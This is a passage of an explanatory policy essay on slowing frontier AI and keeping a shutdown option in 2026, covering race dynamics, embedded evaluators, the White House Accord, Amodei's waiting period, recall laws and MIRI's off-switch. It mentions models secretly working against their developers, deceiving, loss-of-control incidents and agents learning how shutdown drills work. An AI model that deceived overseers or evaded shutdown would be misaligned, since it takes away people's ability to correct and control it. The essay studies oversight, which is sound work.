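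The Chinese commentator Zhou Li thinks the gap between Chinese and American models is still closing. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), Zhou (周, 2026) notes that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, ranked fourth of 189 models in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But the ranking leaves out any unreleased models at American laboratories, and it doesn't show how many months behind Chinese models are.

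If a country slows down alone while its rival keeps its usual pace, the rival catches up once the delay equals the country's lead. With a lead of 4 to 8 months, the country could halve its pace for 8 to 16 months or stop completely for 4 to 8. Either choice delays its progress by only 4 to 8 months, which is less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for researchers, or the year that Gan's learn-then-replay policy needs. If Trump's estimate is right, the United States could delay by at least a year, though he doesn't want it to.

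A rival might slow down once it had nobody to follow. Chinese developers can study American models and, according to American agencies, copy abilities from them, though China's commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless. If a rival were six months behind and moved at half speed once the leader halted, it would need a year to catch up. Slowing down would therefore be safer for the leader than the size of its lead suggests, but the rival could still overtake it if the halt lasted much longer.

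Chip controls are supposed to make the lead last longer. Carlsmith cites efficiency gains that halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months. At that rate, Chinese developers would take about eight months longer to catch up with a paused leader if they had half the chips they would otherwise have, and about 16 months longer if they had a quarter. These estimates are rough, and smuggling or renting computers abroad would reduce the real effect. Kimi K3's ranking suggests that the controls in force before July had not kept Chinese developers far behind.

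Chip controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. In the example, China gets 70 from a compromise acceptable to both countries. If a slowdown also fixed the American lead in place, the compromise might be worth only 50 to China. Mutual restraint would then be worth 45 to China, while rushing alone would still be worth 50, so the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma for China. An American government that wanted both chip controls and a slowdown would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to safe AI services.

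Amodei hopes that widening the lead over the next three to five years will give both countries more room to negotiate. But his own warning about rogue agents concerns a much shorter period, 6 to 12 months. In the meantime, his early, narrow agreements and any limits democratic countries could agree on among themselves would have to reduce the danger.

### Ground lost to authoritarian states

Supporters of restraint concede that democracies may lose their lead if they regulate their laboratories and authoritarian states do not. An agreement could in principle stop every country at its current position, but Carlsmith expects that the leading country would lose some or all of its advantage under many real agreements. He criticises people in AI safety for dismissing this concern, because he thinks a permanent AI-powered dictatorship is a serious possibility.

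Rivals that agreed to a slower pace could also cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective way to check compliance, and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. Secret research on efficient training methods would be similarly hard to detect, and a country that suspected it abroad would be tempted to start its own.

One reply is that racing doesn't protect democracies either. In Carlsmith's example, a democracy that wins the race still has only a 50% chance of surviving. Whoever is ahead can also slow down in ways that give rivals little advantage. They could keep their methods secret, protect their models from theft, and match the other side's restraint month by month instead of stopping first.

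Katja Grace complained in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people were arrogant enough to imagine building a godlike machine but thought it delusional to imagine coordinating with others. Carlsmith draws on her work and agrees that people dismiss cooperation too quickly. Positions in late 2026 are still far from what he would need.

### Advances that pile up

A long ban could be followed by a very large, sudden jump. If efficiency kept doubling every eight months, each chip would be eight times as useful after a two-year ban. If the world's stock of chips also doubled each year, the first developer to resume would have the equivalent of 32 times as much computing power as before.

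Carlsmith lists such an "overhang" among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would not have adapted to abilities that arrived all at once. The overhang also gives countries a growing reason to break the agreement. A country that cheats on the first day of a pause gains a small head start, but one that cheats two years later could gain a system far beyond anything its rivals have.

When the pause ended, governments could raise the limit on computing power gradually, so that developers tested several intermediate models first. Carlsmith's preferred system is similar, since it requires approval at each new level. But this works only if every country accepts a slow restart, and the temptation to jump ahead would be greatest then. Governments could shrink the overhang by also limiting chip production during the pause, though this would leave less computing power for ordinary uses.

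### An authority that nobody could refuse

Someone has to decide when development may continue, and rival countries have no neutral regulator to do it. If the United States wanted approval for a new model, it might have to reveal its best training methods to an international body with Chinese staff. American officials would assume that Beijing would learn those methods at once and could use them in a secret project.

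The countries could share everything, but the leader would give up its advantage. Carlsmith worries about two alternatives, a merged project and one dominant country. Either might give a single group both the most powerful AI and the power to forbid all other AI.

To work, a world authority would have to resist enormous commercial and military pressure. It would need inspectors in data centres, perhaps some surveillance of researchers, and a credible threat of force against any country that expelled the inspectors. This would preserve people's power to refuse superintelligence, but they could not refuse the authority itself. A government that thought the authority was abusing its power could not simply leave, because leaving would look the same as preparing to cheat.

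Smaller countries might have the least choice. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture capital, and says that most developing countries have little influence over the rules. An agreement between the United States and China could bind such countries without asking them.

Carlsmith suggests some safeguards: countries could divide oversight among several independent bodies, require them to work openly, and give their powers an expiry date. However, the race could restart on the day the powers lapsed. The expiry date would offer no protection if countries always renewed the powers for fear of this.

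Members might also enforce an agreement themselves, so that no single body needs overwhelming power. Carlsmith mentions building approved data centres where other countries could easily destroy them if cooperation broke down. This would work mainly for countries with strong militaries, and a false alarm could start a war.

The authority would need less power if it could only prohibit new systems, not approve them. Inspectors who enforce a simple limit on computing power have to count chips, but they don't need to read anyone's code or judge a safety case. The authority would need its most intrusive powers to approve new systems as they become safe. Making an agreement that people can one day lift therefore conflicts with keeping the authority weak enough for them to resist.

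Supporters of restraint can also answer that a race would itself concentrate power. The winning company or government might control superintelligence without being limited by a treaty, inspectors or an expiry date. Carlsmith accepts that a slower pace could give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances, but he doesn't try to judge whether this would outweigh the danger of a central authority.

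## Tools for keeping the choice open

No world authority over AI exists, so for now companies, governments and customers have to rely on tools they can set up themselves. Some of these tools stop a model directly, while others help people notice that they should stop one or make it easier to do without it afterwards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with access close to an employee's. They can make it more likely that someone with the power to stop a model learns of a reason to do so, but they can't stop it themselves.

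Anthropic has given METR the widest access so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

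OpenAI agreed different terms with each of its four assessors in November. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

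The other agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but also publish its findings (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

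Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. An employee who had seen a model misbehave might not want to tell the assessors under these conditions. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects to deepen its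 relationships with the assessors over time.

Evaluators' findings can also be published late. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because publishing it would help attackers. It makes less sense if evaluators find that a new model is unsafe to use for AI research. Suppose a company may use the model to build a successor after 14 days, but the evaluators' report has to wait 60. The model could then have been working on the successor for more than six weeks before anyone outside read the report. Evaluators could avoid this by warning a regulator at once and the public later, if there were a regulator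 with the power to act.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks the whole arrangement leaves too much to the companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that the threat of heavy fines backs them up.

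Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn the same, their money comes from the people they are supposed to check. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

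Anthropic accepts part of this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

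Karpf's broader complaint, written in September, is that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them whenever they get in its way. Two months later Amodei asked for binding law, and wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. That answers the charge that he wants companies to police themselves, but Anthropic would still be helping to write the rules it has to follow. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and Karpf is right that outsiders can't make a company continue an experiment.

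### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

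The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, but doesn't say what finding should lead a company to withdraw a model.

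A voluntary promise can still have some effect. OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the Accord, and critics can now ask every other signatory for its auditor's name.

The board committee is the layer that comes closest to being able to force a halt, because directors can overrule a chief executive. But when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. That dispute wasn't about recalling a model, but a committee that ordered one withdrawn could face the same pressure from employees and investors, as well as from customers.

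### Amodei's five principles

At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI give the details:

- Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to report serious incidents.
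- A government agency or licensed third party would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, regulators could block its release, training or internal use.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
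- Regulators could stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

The fourth principle is the speed limit. Amodei distinguishes ordinary use of AI in research from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that securing and monitoring AI systems matters much more if they can build their own successors.

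An invented example shows how a fixed wait affects this loop. Suppose a new model needs 60 days to build its successor, the successor needs 30, the next one 15, and so on. Suppose also that older models contribute nothing in the meantime.

| Wait before a model may help build the next | Successors in the first year |
|---|---|
| None | No limit after 120 days |
| 14 days | 17 |
| 60 days | 4 |
| 90 days | 2 |

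Real models couldn't keep halving the time forever, because training takes chips and electricity. But the 60-day wait matters most when the loop is fastest. It would barely slow a company whose models take a year to build, while it would greatly slow one whose models took a week. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit caps how far a technology may go in each period, whereas Amodei's limits only how soon each advance can be used to build the next.

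Enforcing the wait requires knowing when a model finished training and what people are doing with it. Anthropic is testing its own 14-day version, which lets staff use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Inspectors would have trouble distinguishing some of that work from capabilities research. Amodei's rule also covers only a much more capable model, so a company might make several smaller advances that each fall below the threshold. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with the last one that completed the full wait.

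If only one company adopts the longer wait, it could lose most of its lead. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November. So the speed limit needs a law more than most of the other principles do.

The fifth principle sets limits on ability instead of computing power, and Amodei leaves it to a qualified agency to choose them. This avoids relying on computing limits that go out of date, but the agency would often have to let a company train a model before it could find out that the model had crossed the line. Like the risk ceilings that Gan studied, the rule works only if somebody can measure danger reasonably well.

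thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that they have enough force. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much, and says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with Californian law and another that it actually uses. He and Amodei agree that states should be free to pass stricter rules, and that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

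### Legal power to block or recall a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei modelled his earlier proposal for blocking and reversing releases on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test models for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could make those dangers worse. The government could then block or deter the use of an unsafe model. In November he extended the proposal to training and internal use. This would cover cases like the July attack, which happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents.

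The FAA's record is encouraging and worrying. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, while airlines flew other aircraft. But it acted only after two crashes had killed 346 people and regulators in China and Europe had already grounded the plane. It had also let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. An AI regulator that relied on company tests could make the same mistake.

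The opposite danger is that officials would use the power too freely. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called the regulator the plan's single point of failure. He complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it (Freedom Bunker). In the earlier essay, Amodei did ask for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic has good reason to want them after its dispute with the Pentagon. Public reasons for every order, a quick appeal to a court and an expiry date would make abuse harder. But a court that suspended an emergency order too easily could leave a dangerous model running.

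The US government has no general power of this kind yet. To restrict Fable and Mythos in June, it had to use an export-control order aimed at foreign nationals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an executive order on advanced AI, a proposal from OpenAI for federal rules and a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, all from the same month. A separate White House proposal would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress hadn't enacted it when AGORA collected the text in July.

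Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2026, and can fine a company that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers only the European market. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and a recall can't delete copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

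California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let the state block or recall a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to completely shut down their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

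California can still go to court, and in November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state's attorney general called one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" (ITPro). A judge might eventually order changes, but this is a slow way to stop a model, since the suit began four months after the attack.

### MIRI's off-switch

Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Canadian parliamentarians that an off-switch is the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose strict limits on very powerful general systems if there is the political will. He said that building one wouldn't mean shutting down all AI development (transcript on openparliament.ca). Building an off-switch is close to what Carlsmith calls building the brakes.

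MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes one form the limits could take. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on a council that could change the rules. The council would regulate new training runs according to how many operations they use.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
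| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes room for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

To enforce these rules, the coalition would have to find the world's AI chips. Its members would combine sales records, data on electricity use, intelligence, inspections and reports from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need physical access until engineers built tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips.

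The limit on unmonitored chips supports the limit on training. If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if better methods cut the operations needed by a factor of three each year, the rate MIRI cites, then after three years the same 16 chips could match that result in about 27 days. Ordinary home computers might eventually become dangerous too, and MIRI doubts that anyone could or should monitor those.

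This is why the draft also restricts research. MIRI says such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but thinks they could be narrow because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A single discovery can also undermine the limits without warning. According to an estimate in the paper, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

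MIRI proposes introducing all this in stages. Governments would start with measures that build confidence and make their AI work more transparent, then take more demanding steps as political support grew. Arms control has often developed this way. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September resembles an early step, though neither government has presented it as one.

Going slowly, however, could force governments to adopt much more intrusive controls. The draft controls training and mostly leaves the use of finished models alone. If a developer trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran it. Developers are closer to training such a model now than when MIRI published the draft in late 2025.

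MIRI also chose to leave the chips in place. This preserves today's uses of AI and would make the halt easy to lift, but also easy to break. A country that expelled the inspectors could start training at once, whereas if the coalition had dismantled the chips and factories, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI's proposal relies on strong verification and on members' willingness to respond, first with diplomacy and sanctions and then with other ways of disrupting the project.

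The conditions for lifting the halt are still undecided. MIRI suggests a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions are better than none, but somebody would have to decide when they were met.

As of December 2026, the agreement is still a draft. Anthropic has suggested a looser "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause development, citing treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a model, according to Scientific American. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't believe it was a genuine call to slow down. Under the missile treaty between Washington and Moscow, both sides destroyed a whole class of weapons, with inspections, but the treaty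 ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

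The bill would preserve the choice not to build superintelligence, at least in the United States. Its list of precursors responds to Barnett's worry that a government can't safely wait until the dangerous system exists. But a list written in advance can cover too much, and Reason makes that objection in its headline. If systems that millions of people already use had the listed traits, the government would have to take those systems away or leave the law unenforced.

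Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This ban is closer to Amodei's waiting period, but it would still need to define how much human involvement makes self-improvement less than "full" and give inspectors a way to check that involvement.

### Tools against dependence

All the legal tools can fail if people need a system too much to give it up. Employers, public services and customers can reduce that need themselves, often without a new law.

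A fallback run by people lets an organisation switch its AI off and still do the most important work. Ireland's health service had to use one in May 2021, when a ransomware attack led it to shut down all its computer systems. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took about four months. Staff could still treat urgent cases because they knew how to work without computers.

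In Han and Boyle's terms, a fallback raises the level of service that remains after a complete shutdown. Their invented delivery company can make no deliveries when it switches off its agents. If human dispatchers could handle half the deliveries, and towns could manage with half for two weeks, a shutdown would be bearable. The company would have to run a drill to measure how many deliveries the dispatchers could handle. An estimate in a contingency plan would probably be too optimistic, because it would count people who had left or had never done the work.

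Staff who may have to work without AI need regular practice to stay competent. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to have replaced it, and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. For AI, managers would need to measure how well staff work without it, as the studies of endoscopists did. They could do this on days chosen at random, so that nobody could save the easy cases for them. Aviation authorities advise pilots to practise manual flying, but few other professions have comparable guidance on working without AI.

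Being able to change supplier protects a customer from one company's decisions. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers move elsewhere, normally after no more than two months' notice, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act goes further for banks and insurers, requiring them to have tested exit plans for computer services that support critical functions. Both laws probably cover many AI services sold through the cloud. But a bank's exit plan would not work against an order that applied to every advanced model.

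An approval with an expiry date, like the ones for Utah's pilots, ends unless somebody renews it. But renewal can become routine. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then renewed them repeatedly until some lapsed in March 2020, when lawmakers couldn't agree. So an expiry date can work, though it may take a long time. It would have more force if renewal also required a recent trial without the AI.

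These tools cost money every year, and most of them will seem wasteful until somebody needs them. Their one political advantage is that people can support them without believing in superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, already favours resilience over drastic measures. A hospital that can work without AI is also better prepared for a power cut or a supplier's bankruptcy.

### Whether anyone would use them

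A tool that nobody has rehearsed using may fail the first time, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September, or the people in charge may not dare to use it. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced an untried rule that halted trading after a sharp fall. It halted trading on the first day and again three days later, and traders seemed to sell faster because they feared the next halt. Regulators suspended the rule within the week.

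Rehearsals would reveal some of these problems while they were still easy to fix. A company could withdraw one model for an hour at a quiet time, and a regulator could practise issuing an order and checking that the company had obeyed it. Later drills should come without warning, since staff can prepare for an announced drill in ways they couldn't for an emergency. AI agents might learn how a shutdown works by going through one, so developers shouldn't use all their methods in any one drill.

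Drills are less useful for testing officials' resolve. An official risks a few complaints by switching off a popular system for an hour, but might end their own career by switching it off for a month over a danger that never becomes visible. A rule set in advance about which findings require a halt would take some of the responsibility off that one person. Most of the tools in the table below still lack such a rule.

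| Tool | What people can take back | Who can use it | What they must be able to see | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Evaluators report, the company decides | Training, internal use, what staff know | Working at Anthropic, starting at OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Whatever the company chooses to withdraw | Company boards | Internal and outside audits | Signed, not legally binding |
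| Speed limit on self-improvement | A new model's role in building the next | Companies now, an agency under Amodei's plan | When training ended, what the model is doing | 14-day trial at Anthropic, 60 to 90 days proposed |
| US power to block a model | Release, training or internal use | A federal agency | Results of independent tests | Proposed |
| EU AI Act | A model on the EU market | European Commission | Evidence from the company and from testing | In force |
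| California's SB 53 | Nothing directly | Attorney general, through fines | Safety frameworks and incident reports | In force |
| MIRI's off-switch | Permission for large training runs | A coalition led by the US and China | Chips, training runs, some research | Draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permission to build superintelligence in the US | Federal government | "Precursor" traits | Introduced, not law |
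| Human fallback and practice | Reliance on AI for essential work | Employers and public services | How well people work without AI | Patchy, mostly voluntary |
| Changing supplier | One company's model | Customers | Which models they use, whether a switch works | Some EU rules for cloud services and finance |
| Expiring approvals | Permission to use a system | Legislatures and regulators | Results with and without the AI | Used in Utah's pilots |
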